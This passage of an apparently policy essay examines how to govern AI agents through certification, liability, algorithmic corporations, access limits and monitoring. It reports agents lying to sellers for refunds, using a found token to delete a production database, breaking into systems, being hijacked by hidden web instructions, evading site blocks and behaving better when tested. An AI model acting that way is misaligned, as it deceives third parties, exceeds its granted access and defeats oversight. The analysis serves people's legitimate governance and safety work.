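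### What a certifier can actually test

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) doubts that anyone can yet check compliance with these duties, because reliable records of why an agent acted do not exist. An agent can explain its reasoning, but the explanation may be inaccurate. If an assistant picks a worse hotel, an auditor may struggle to tell whether it misjudged the customer's tastes or favoured a business partner.

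This is a serious problem for the duty of loyalty, but less so for some other duties. An auditor can check whether an agent keeps records, or whether it passes its authority to others without permission. An auditor can even partly test loyalty without relying on the agent's explanations, for example by giving an assistant 1,000 invented travellers and changing only which hotels pay commission. If the assistant's choices follow the commission, it is disloyal, whatever reasons it gives. This test would not settle a complaint about one booking, and a provider might make its agent behave better whenever the agent recognised a test.

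Goodman thinks the law can act before methods are perfect, because a legal duty can push people to invent them if capable institutions back it. But she also has doubts about the FTC as that institution. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may fire the heads of independent agencies, and she worries that an FTC under political pressure would decide who may register.

### Customers who want cheap agents, and certifiers who want customers

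Safety checks cost money and slow an agent down. If customers can't tell a careful assistant at 2.30 euros per booking from a careless one at 2 euros, they will probably choose the cheaper one, and careful developers will lose business. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this danger and hope that certificates will let developers charge more for safer agents. That may work when the customer bears the risk, as with a lost hotel payment, but not when the victims are other people. Someone who uses an agent to make sales calls has little reason to pay extra so that it annoys strangers less. In those cases the market's rules have to require the safeguards or impose a charge for the harm.

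Baxi offers a mathematical proof that agents would earn most by becoming more robust. The proof assumes paid work exists for agents at every certification level. His design also requires all trade to go through formal contracts that software can check. Both conditions are plausible inside a closed market, but much ordinary work, such as finding a "cheap but flexible" trip, does not fit such a contract.

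Certifiers face a similar temptation. *Both eyes open* (2023) models regulatory markets in which AI companies choose among competing regulators. A company that expects to fail a strict inspection has an incentive to choose a lenient inspector. The poor record of the TRUSTe privacy seal suggests that this problem arises in practice.

The draft AI AGENT Act addresses the most obvious conflict of interest by denying recognition to any certifier that a single provider or platform owns, or that gets most of its revenue from one. But a certifier could earn a third of its income from each of three providers it certifies and still qualify. A stronger rule might have the FTC assign certifiers at random, or pay them from a common fund. The re-inspections described earlier would also help, provided the government withdrew the licences of certifiers that passed bad agents.

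### Trade outside the market

These mechanisms all depend on voluntary participation in the market. A developer who doesn't want to post a deposit can have its agent deal directly with any website that doesn't require one. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill does not address agents that operate a user's web browser and appear to the platform as the user. An agent that lost its registration might still access the platform this way.

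*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations agree to common rules, as in a marketplace with deposits and certificates. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, with no central authority, and many of the necessary controls are beyond any single organisation's reach. The proposals for agent markets and private certifiers fit the second setting best, but a person running an agent on a laptop is usually in the third.

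Governments could try to get more agents registered. Tomašev and colleagues mention laws that would make it illegal to trade with unregistered agents, but such a ban would do little where websites can't recognise an agent. Access to valuable customers may persuade more developers to register than a ban would. Warner's bill uses that incentive by offering registered agents access to the largest platforms.

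Nobody has yet tested most of this design at scale. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures still need development and recommend supervised trials, such as having agents manage a university's electricity or divide water among farms. Such trials could show whether deposits and charges change how agents behave. They would show less about whether agents stay in the market, because a university can decide which agents connect to its grid.

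## The view that liability after harm should do most of the work

Supporters of liability would let people run agents without asking permission, and would make whoever is responsible pay when an agent does harm. People who stay out of a supervised market can still be sued. Courts would not need a list of a million developers, because they would act only when someone complained, and the victim would usually bring much of the evidence, such as emails, orders and bank statements. Developers and users who expected to pay for harm would also have a reason to supervise their own agents, which they know better than an inspector could.

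In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) gives liability two purposes: to compensate victims and to make the people who build and run agents more careful. A rule can achieve one without the other. If a developer is fully insured at a flat premium, victims get their money but the developer has little reason to take more care.

### A purchasing agent that cheats a seller

Suppose a café owner in the United States wants to buy a used espresso machine for as little as possible. She uses a purchasing agent run by a small procurement firm. A freelance developer built the agent for the firm using a large provider's model. The agent buys a machine from a dealer for $4,000. After delivery, although nobody told it to lie, the agent emails the dealer a false report of a cracked boiler with a generated photograph, and the dealer refunds $1,000 to the café owner.

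The dealer's simplest claim is for the money back. A court can usually order someone to return a payment she received because of a false statement, even if she didn't know it was false. But this remedy gives nobody much reason to prevent the next lie, since the worst that can happen is having to return what the agent took.

Damages for fraud are harder to get, because fraud ordinarily requires a person who knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. To get around this, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that the people who design, deploy and use AI programs, which they describe as risky agents without intentions, be held to objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. A business would then owe the dealer as much care when it used software as when it sent an employee.

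Agency law, the law on people who act for others, offers another route. US law doesn't recognise software as a legal agent, which must be a person or an organisation that can hold rights, so Kolt uses agency law as a model for new rules. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, a principal is liable for a wrong that she authorised or later ratified. The café owner authorised the purchase but not the lie. If she learns that the crack was invented and keeps the $1,000, she has probably ratified the lie. A principal is also liable for her own negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent. The café owner could be liable on this ground if she had ignored complaints from other sellers.

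The procurement firm may be a better defendant. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes legal scholar Anat Lior's test for identifying the principal, which considers who is involved, who has the power to supervise and who can directly control the agent's actions. The café owner set the goal, but the firm can read the agent's emails and change its instructions. Courts in other countries might reason differently, since most of this scholarship draws only on the common law of countries such as the United States and Britain.

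A rule based only on control would let the firm reduce its liability by supervising less. Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The firm could have had an employee approve every damage claim, and the developer could have built in that step. The provider could perhaps have trained the model to lie less, and it has by far the most money.

Negligence and product liability would divide the blame differently. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, said at a panel that a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury (Keith 2026, *Panel*). The dealer would probably argue that the firm let its agent send damage claims without anyone checking them. Product liability concerns defects and missing warnings, so it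 would put more of the blame on the developer and the model provider, but a court would first have to accept that the agent or the model is a product.

| Party | Most promising claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Café owner (user) | Return of the $1,000, or ratification if she keeps it after learning of the lie | She neither ordered the lie nor knew about it |
| Procurement firm (deployer) | Negligent supervision | The dealer must show that the firm could have foreseen such a lie |
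| Freelance developer | Negligent design, or a defective product | He may have little money |
| Model provider | A defective model, or missing warnings | The fault may lie in the developer's instructions |

All the dealer's negligence and product claims could also fail because US courts often refuse damages for them when the victim has lost only money, with no injury or property damage. He could more easily sue over an agent that crashed a delivery van into his shop than over one that cheated him by email.

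Kolt doubts that foreseeability is a suitable requirement for systems that behave so unpredictably, because nobody would then be liable for the most surprising harms. This problem may shrink with time, since a firm can hardly claim that it didn't expect its agent to lie to sellers after enough such cases have been published. Kolt also sees a risk in the familiar rule that specialists owe more care than generalists. Companies such as OpenAI and Google might respond by leaving specialised agents to smaller companies, whose agents could be less safe.

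Some scholars think the existing rules need little change. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argued in 2025 that technical and commercial systems already constrain agents considerably, and that responsibility should stay with people and the firms that deploy agents. That seems right for the café case, where every possible defendant is a person or a company and the main dispute is over how to divide liability among them. Keith's panellists were less sure about agents that a user deliberately turns to crime, open-source models that several people have modified, and harms that no person intended. A user who orders a fraud is easy to blame, but everyone else in the chain can then point to her guilt as a defence.

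### Rulings and enforcement so far

The clearest rulings concern what AI systems told people. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided a dispute between Air Canada and a customer, Jake Moffatt. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Moffatt that customers could claim a bereavement discount after booking. According to International Business Times Australia's *AI Safety for Business*, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including the chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Its decision binds only the two parties.

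*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries, even though users can check the answers themselves. In both cases, a company had published a statement on its own site, so the courts did not have to trace an action through a chain of developers and users.

Legal action over what agents do gathered pace after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* lists four steps in four days:

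- On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI temporarily from developing new models unless an outside group approved its safety measures.
- On 29 September, a Californian nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, under a state law on unfair competition.
- On 30 September, an FTC investigation into possible liability for harm to consumers became public.
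- On 1 October, California's attorney general announced that the state had served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents.

These are requests, claims and investigations, not findings of liability. Legal experts told the newspaper that courts had largely yet to confront harm from AI systems that act without their makers' knowledge. But enforcers have been fairly clear about whom they would pursue. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Rieke likewise said at the panel that lawyers would go after the company rather than the model.

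Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), if an agent hacks something, the bill would expose both its developers and the businesses that run it to civil and criminal liability. Keith's panellists warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because an agent did something unlawful.

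Most of this activity concerns OpenAI, which has an address, records and money, so we can learn little from it about how courts would handle a small developer. Brinsa describes an incident closer to that situation. In April 2026, a coding agent made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working for PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran into a login problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the firm's production database. If a car rental business had lost bookings, the obvious company to sue would have been PocketOS, with which it had a contract. PocketOS was itself a victim and probably had less money than either Cursor or Anthropic.

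### How large a penalty has to be

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as a decision about costs and benefits. The condition for deterring someone who reasons this way, and is indifferent to risk, is the same as for deposits in agent markets, with a penalty F in place of the deposit:

p × F > G

As before, p is the chance that he is caught and made to pay, and G is what he gains. But a court has to collect the penalty afterwards, unlike a market that takes a deposit in advance.

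Suppose a dishonest developer gains $1,000 each time his agent makes a false damage claim, and has a 1 in 500 chance of paying for it. The penalty must then exceed $500,000. Odds that long are quite possible for small frauds. Perhaps one seller in ten realises that the claim was false, one in five of those thinks the money is worth pursuing, one in five of those can trace the agent to a person, and half of those win and collect. Multiplying these invented figures gives

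1/10 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/500

If every seller who pursued a claim could trace the agent, the chance would rise to 1 in 100, and the penalty would still have to exceed $100,000.

Civil courts rarely award anything like that for a $1,000 loss. Ordinary damages equal the loss, so the developer would pay an average of $2 per fraud. US courts can add punitive damages, but the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that these should seldom reach ten times the ordinary damages. Adding nine times the loss would raise the average cost to $20. Prison deters more strongly and also deters people with no money, but prosecutors would have to prove intent, and they can't pursue thousands of $1,000 cases.

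The same odds affect honest developers, who are probably far more common. Suppose a badly written instruction causes an agent to make ten false damage claims a year, costing sellers $10,000 in total. A check that would prevent these claims costs $300 a year. At odds of 1 in 500, the developer expects to pay $20 a year in damages, so he saves money by leaving the check out. He may add it anyway because he wants to be fair or keep his customers, but the threat of a lawsuit gives him little reason to.

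### Developers who cannot pay

A developer with $20,000 in assets can lose at most $20,000, even if the penalty is $500,000. A 1 in 500 chance of losing that much deters him only from frauds that gain less than $40. Raising the penalty to $10 million would not deter him from larger ones.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem, meaning that a judgment has no effect on someone who can't pay it. It arises even if courts catch everyone. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of $1 million. The average loss is $10,000 a year, so it would be worth spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But the developer can lose only his $20,000, so his own average loss is $200 a year, and he has no financial reason to spend more than that on safety. He could lose even less by running the agent through a company with $500 in the bank, unless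 a court made him pay the company's debts.

Compulsory insurance would provide money for victims. Keith's panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which US nuclear operators carry private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident. That law covers about a hundred licensed reactors. With a million developers, someone would have to check who had bought insurance, which would require the register that liability was supposed to make unnecessary. Compulsory insurance works for a much larger number of drivers, but their cars have number plates and the police can stop them. Insurance also does little about deliberate fraud, which insurers normally refuse to cover.

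Victims could instead sue larger companies further up the chain. This fits Kolt's test, because a model provider can pay and one improvement to its model might prevent false damage claims by thousands of services. A provider liable for all of those claims would also have reason to fund the improvement, even if no single developer would. But a provider usually can't tell whether a cracked boiler reported by a service is real. If it had to pay for harms it couldn't detect, it would probably raise its prices or turn away small customers, and some of those customers would move to open-weight models.

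Providers are also trying to shift responsibility back to their business customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated commercial terms make these customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The espresso dealer never agreed to those terms, so they probably would not stop him from suing the provider. But if he won, the provider might use them to recover the money from the procurement firm. The dealer would be compensated, but the firm could go bankrupt over a fault it could not fix.

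Class actions let people recover losses too small to pursue alone. If one booking agent overcharges 50,000 customers by $4 each, no customer will hire a lawyer, but together they have a claim for $200,000. The case would be fairly simple because the same instructions caused every overcharge. A class action raises the chance that a wrongdoer has to pay, and so reduces the penalty needed to deter wrongdoing. It works much less well if 10,000 developers each overcharge five people, because a court would have to examine 10,000 different agents. Contracts can also prevent class actions, since many companies require their users to settle disputes one by one in private arbitration.

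### Making the AI itself answerable

All these remedies make a person or an ordinary company pay. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that this will not be enough as agents act for longer with less supervision. In their opening example, an imaginary case set in 2030, a man accepts an offer from his Claude app to improve his home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service running on another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The records point to a version of Claude that nobody claims, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

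In this story, finding the human responsible for an action requires what the paper calls thin identity, which the identifiers and delegation tokens described earlier are attempts to provide. The paper distinguishes this from thick identity, which would divide the AI systems themselves into lasting units, each with consistent goals, so that a penalty could fall on the unit that made the decision.

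Arbel and colleagues want thick identity for two reasons. Human owners may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even a careful, wealthy owner can't check every decision, because the purpose of using an agent is to avoid making those decisions. They compare holding only the owner liable to a law that could punish only Walmart when one of its employees commits murder. The employee would have no legal reason to hold back. The penalty also has to reach the right target. Punishing one identical twin for what the other did won't deter the guilty one unless she cares what happens to her sister. Similarly, closing one copy of an agent may not deter a group of copies that all pursue the same goal.

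Their solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. AI systems would run it, and its human owners would be publicly identifiable. It could hold money, make contracts and go to court in its own name. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key that authorised the company's actions, and could give other AI systems narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. A public registry would let a seller check these permissions before accepting an order. The A-corp would be responsible for everything done with its key, so a court would not need to decide which of 17 copies of an AI system had sent a false email.

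Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop by itself. Whatever an AI system is trying to achieve, it needs money and computing power, and the A-corp holds both. If a manager shared its key with systems pursuing other goals, they would soon spend the company's money, and the A-corp would run out of funds and close. The A-corps that survived would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and would avoid breaking the law because fines would leave them with less to spend. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps, and require businesses to check their credentials.

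Arbel and colleagues reject the objection that this treats software as if it were human. They argue that a fine can influence an AI system that doesn't fear it, as long as the system changes its plans when some actions become more expensive, and that current agents already adjust to costs and obstacles. Kolt's work suggests a harder problem, which is that agents often do harm because they are bad at a task, and a fine can't make them better at it. He also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that an AI program that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. The espresso agent, for example, would have a reason to protect its A-corp's balance at the café owner's expense. Arbel and colleagues accept that an owner whose AI manager had different goals might take the money out and close the company.

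Other critics worry about what A-corps would do with their money. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, argues for banning companies run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime and could move to whichever country had the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could deny unregistered A-corps access to their markets and to computing power. Another objection is that an AI system might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to stop obeying. They answer that authorities could at least see and seize those resources, and that other A-corps would want to protect the system they traded in. If A-corps came to own much of the economy, they add, governments could tax them and voters could restrict them. That reply assumes governments could still act against companies their economies depended on.

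Limited liability is a more immediate problem, because under the paper's proposal an A-corp's owners would normally lose only what they had invested. Suppose the café owner puts $5,000 into one. Registration makes the agent easy to trace, which on the earlier figures raises the chance of paying for a fraud to 1 in 100. The threat of losing the whole $5,000 would then deter the A-corp only from frauds that gained less than $50. Arbel and colleagues note that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and that sellers might refuse to deal with a poorly funded A-corp. They are also open to removing limited liability if it works badly. But a café owner with few assets of her own still couldn't pay a large judgment, and a high capital requirement, like a large deposit, would exclude many honest small businesses.

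## The view that limiting access is better than watching conduct

Some people would rather restrict what agents can reach, and make the systems they act on harder to damage, than watch what agents do. A café owner who could never pay a large judgment can still keep her agent from causing a large loss, for example by giving it a payment card with a $400 limit instead of access to her bank account. Some supporters of this approach doubt that anyone can reliably watch a billion actions a day, and others think nobody should have the power to try.

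In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the models, where attackers use them. In phishing, for example, an attacker might have AI scan social media for people who reveal personal details, write each of them a persuasive email and then use the passwords they hand over. A marketing company could ask for much the same email, so the request alone doesn't show whether the sender is a criminal. Email filters and browser warnings work whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and engineers have spent decades improving them against human criminals.

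A model could judge a request better if it knew more about the person making it. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model would then hold a lot of personal information that someone could steal. Giving it that information would also break the principle of least privilege, a basic rule of computer security that gives each program only the access its task requires.

They contrast two approaches to control. Nonproliferation keeps powerful AI in few hands and puts decisions with governments and model companies. Resilience leaves decisions with deployers and users where possible, and prepares society to withstand harm. They expect nonproliferation to fail badly if a model leaks, and to need ever harsher measures as powerful AI becomes easier to get. They also think watching the data centres where companies train models will become less practical as training gets cheaper.

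Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes an earlier attempt to control software. The US government restricted exports of encryption, proposed a back door into private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and the executive branch eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan object mainly to central control over what people may build and publish. They support some monitoring, including early warning systems and compulsory reporting of AI failures.

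### What engineers can restrict

The simplest restriction is a narrow permission. In TechRadar's *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, the head of Estonia's e-Residency programme compares many agents to an assistant who is given your passport, bank card and office keys to book one flight. A business could instead let an agent prepare a payment but not approve it. The permission might expire automatically after one purchase or one working day. In June 2026, Estonia began developing a state registration system that would restrict agents to such permissions.

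Engineers can also run an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it has only the files it needs and can contact only approved addresses. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. In a sandbox without that file, it would not have found the token. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

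Websites can set their own limits on agents. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a file called agents.txt, in which a site would state how much each kind of agent may use it. In the paper's example, a personal agent can read 100,000 tokens a day without logging in, while a subscriber's agent gets unlimited access if it presents a delegation token. Another rule in the example refuses access to "malicious-bot", but this works only if the site can tell which agents are malicious.

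### One mandate for one day

Suppose the café owner wants an agent to restock her kitchen on Tuesday. She lets it buy from two suppliers, a coffee roaster and a dairy, and spend up to $400 in total before midnight.

She could put these limits in the agent's instructions, but the agent might misread them, or a hidden instruction on a web page might lead it to ignore them. The limits are much stronger if her bank issues a card that works only with those two businesses, only on Tuesday and only up to $400.

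| What goes wrong | Does the mandate prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A stranger sends the agent an invoice | Yes, because the stranger is not a named supplier |
| The agent orders 400 cartons of milk instead of 40 | Yes, if they cost more than $400 |
| Someone hijacks the agent on Wednesday | Yes, because the card has expired |
| A thief posing as the dairy sends new bank details | Only if the mandate fixes the account as well as the name |
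| The agent buys $400 of oat milk that nobody wants | No |
| The agent favours the roaster's most expensive beans because it earns commission | No |
| The agent falsely tells the roaster that the beans arrived stale, and gets a refund | No, because the mandate limits spending, not messages |

The agent can spend at most $400. If 1,000 agents a day went wrong, as in the earlier monitoring example, and each had this limit, they could spend at most $400,000 in total. Nobody would have to review a million flags to keep the loss that low. The main advantage of limits when there are very many agents is that they work even if nobody detects the misconduct.

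Limits can also block legitimate purchases. If the café needs $450 of supplies before a busy weekend, the payment fails and the owner has to step in. Raising the limit to $2,000 would avoid the interruption but multiply the possible loss by five. Expiry dates have a similar weakness. If she lets the mandate renew automatically every working day, an agent could spend $100,000 in 250 days without her noticing the waste.

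An agent may be unable to tell whether a purchase fits its budget. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), by de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues at the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, examined what shops tell agents before a purchase. One resort's page gave a nightly rate but did not mention tax, so an agent could not work out the total. Across 330 online stores, their software could determine the full price at only 18, partly because it could read too little of many sites. A card limit still stops an overspend at the checkout, but an agent that has to check the budget itself must give up or guess when it cannot determine the full price.

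### How websites treat agents that identify themselves

Most websites that try to control automated visitors start with robots.txt, a file listing the pages the site owner asks bots not to visit. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), which covers 11,100 landing pages, reports that 12.7% of sites told AI crawlers by name to keep out, 27.2% told all bots to keep out, and only 1.8% expressly allowed AI crawlers. Zyte sells web-scraping services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

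These rules are only requests. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3%. By late 2025, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, TollBit's figure was about 30% overall and 42% for the bot that fetches pages at ChatGPT users' request. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, but it counts agents in Europe instead of requests, so the fall from 30% to 15% does not show that compliance improved. TollBit sells a paywall for bots, and it can only count the bots it recognises.

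PPC Land reports that OpenAI and Perplexity say robots.txt may not apply when a person has asked for the page, and that Google says its agents that fetch pages for users generally ignore it. Anthropic says all its bots comply. Bots can also conceal their identity. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts how the web security company Cloudflare found Perplexity using undeclared software identities and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler. According to *FP-Agent* (2026), many browsing agents send a generic browser identification, and some never identify themselves.

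Agents that identify themselves openly can get worse treatment than those that don't. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent two openly labelled programs to the websites of four large merchants, and three of the sites refused them at the pages with prices. An AI assistant working in a person's own browser, with the person approving each step, sent the browser's usual identification and could read all three sites. Developers have little reason to label their agents if websites turn labelled agents away.

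Refusals were less common in a larger sample. Neither labelled program could read the home page at 105 of 555 merchant sites (18.9%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail and 43% for travel, though the travel group had only 35 sites. All 555 were named clients of two payment companies, so they do not represent the whole web.

A site that refuses every agent has not checked anyone's authority. To check it, a site needs a way to receive and verify a mandate, and few shops seem ready to deal with agents on formal terms. Of the 429 sites that the researchers could check for a Universal Commerce Protocol profile, only 28 had published one. The protocol is a standard for checkout between agents and businesses.

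### Requests that nobody reads

Agents can also pause and ask their users before doing anything risky. The best evidence on whether users read these requests comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests. That rate alone does not show that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

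An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own files.

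Many users set up the agent so that they don't see permission requests. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Anthropic says 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules that are almost as broad. A rule that allows Python, for instance, lets the agent run any program it writes in that language. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

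Anthropic used these figures to justify replacing most requests with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People blocked only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have caught 943. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, but such a wide gap is hard to dismiss. This change also means that one of the best-known limits on agents now depends on a monitor. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

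Fewer and more meaningful requests might keep people's attention. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests, though the rejected plans may just have been poor. Earlier figures from Anthropic suggested that about 0.8% of agents' tool calls were irreversible. An agent that took 100 actions a day and asked only about the irreversible ones would interrupt its owner less than once a day, but it would have to know in advance which ones they were.

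### Failures that nobody foresaw

Srikumar and Nguyen accept that sandboxes and capability limits matter, but they argue that limits alone are enough only if someone can predict the failures. They see monitoring as a way to catch failures that nobody can predict.

Two of their own examples suggest this is only partly right. In one, hidden text on a web page directed Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract login details. If the agent could have opened only the site it was working on, the attack would have failed, even if the designer had never heard of hidden instructions. In the other, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker send an email that made the agent pass on a user's sensitive files, without the user clicking anything. An office assistant needs to read both emails and files, so to prevent the leak, a designer would have had to notice the danger of combining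 that access with a way to send information out.

Designers who limit access need to foresee which access is dangerous, but not every way an agent might misuse it. Identifying dangerous access is fairly easy with money, because a $400 limit caps spending whatever causes the overspending. It is harder with information, because a leaked file may be worthless or may ruin a company. Monitors can also miss behavior that nobody expected.

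Limits can also make monitoring easier. If the café's agent tries to pay a business not on its list, the bank can refuse the payment and tell the owner. Such an alert would probably deserve her attention more often than a flag on an ordinary purchase.

### Fraud within the limits

The café owner's mandate protects her from her agent, but it does little to stop her from using the agent to harm others. If she wanted to cheat the roaster, she could give the agent permission to send complaints and receive refunds. Likewise, each step of a phishing attack can use access that the agent's owner properly granted.

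The banks, email companies and shops that agents deal with therefore have to set the limits that protect other people. If an email company lets each account send 100 messages a day, a fraudster needs 10,000 accounts to send a million in one day. This is a serious obstacle only if accounts are hard to get.

Changing the transaction itself can work better. The espresso dealer in the earlier example lost $1,000 because he accepted a photograph of a cracked boiler. If he had insisted on inspecting the machine before paying a refund, the lie would probably have failed, whether it came from a person or an agent. But honest customers would also have to wait for their money, and an inspection would cost too much for a $10 claim.

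Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to help defenders as well, because software companies can use it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. They point to tools that already find vulnerabilities at a scale no person can match, and that have been freely available for years and become an important part of defence. But they admit that earlier transitions were painful. When viruses and worms first spread online, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

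### Who defends a small website

A large bank can test its systems constantly, but a village school may depend on one technician who visits twice a month. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places at real risk. They want governments to fund AI-assisted security tests for them and to reward experts who report flaws. They concede that resilience needs action from far more people than nonproliferation does, and that the US government is not known for doing this sort of work well. Until someone pays for these improvements, an agent that fails to break into a bank can still attack a less protected target, such as a school.

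Small sites that could never build their own protection can hire a company to filter their visitors. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains and offers basic controls free. Lee and Becker of Cloudflare explain in *Your site, your rules* that the company blocks bots by default unless their operators have shown that they identify themselves honestly and do not abuse their access. For domains new to its service, it has also blocked agents by default on pages with advertisements since 15 September 2026.

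But a shop that turns agents away may also lose customers. In a related case, PPC Land cites a study by Rutgers and Wharton researchers, who found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. Those crawlers collect pages and do not buy anything, so the figure may differ for shops.

Relying on a few filtering companies also weakens the argument for resilience, which is that many separate defences are better than a single chokepoint. If Cloudflare wrongly refuses to verify a small developer's agent, that agent could lose access to much of the web at once. Lee and Becker acknowledge that their system of trust may not reach beyond users "who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

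### Gatekeepers with agents of their own

Large platforms can defend themselves, but they may also use security as a reason to shut out competitors. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent Muse while offering its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping. Amazon cites security and privacy. It also expects to earn nearly $84 billion from advertising this year, much of it from merchants who pay for prominent places in its search results. Those places are worth less if agents do the searching. eBay and Kohl's restrict agents to varying degrees, while Walmart and Best Buy welcome them.

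Amazon has also tried to keep agents out through the courts, suing Perplexity over an assistant that shopped through customers' accounts without identifying itself as AI. In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), an appeals court lifted that order on 4 August. It held that Amazon would probably lose under federal and Californian computer-crime laws because the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the customer's machine and sent back instructions but never contacted Amazon directly. The court also found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing.

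Civil liberties groups had supported Perplexity on this point. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, staff attorney Jake Karr calls the ruling "a win for user control". He also thinks it protects journalists and researchers who study online platforms. If a website could make it a crime to use a tool it disliked, it could stop people from automating access to their own information.

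The ruling is narrower than it may seem. Cooley notes that an agent whose maker contacts Amazon's servers directly might be treated differently, and that Amazon can still sue for breach of contract. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its decision in place in September. In the lower court, a judge dismissed parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit but allowed its claims about iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

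The August ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit anyone's agent. Amazon can still use technical barriers, and PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) reports that it has changed its code to keep out competitors. Warner's bill would make the largest platforms admit registered agents, but some refusals would still be reasonable. One test of a refusal is whether the platform applies the same rule to its own assistant. A limit of 100 orders an hour for every agent is probably a security measure. If only competitors must obey the limit, the platform should have to explain what extra risk they create.

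## Whether misconduct can be found in time

Access limits would matter much less if someone reliably caught misconduct before it did damage. Provider screening needs monitors that can pick out a few harmful actions among millions of ordinary ones, and activity logs help little unless someone examines them. People who favour access limits expect monitors to fail often. Deposits and lawsuits can work after the harm, but only if someone eventually notices it.

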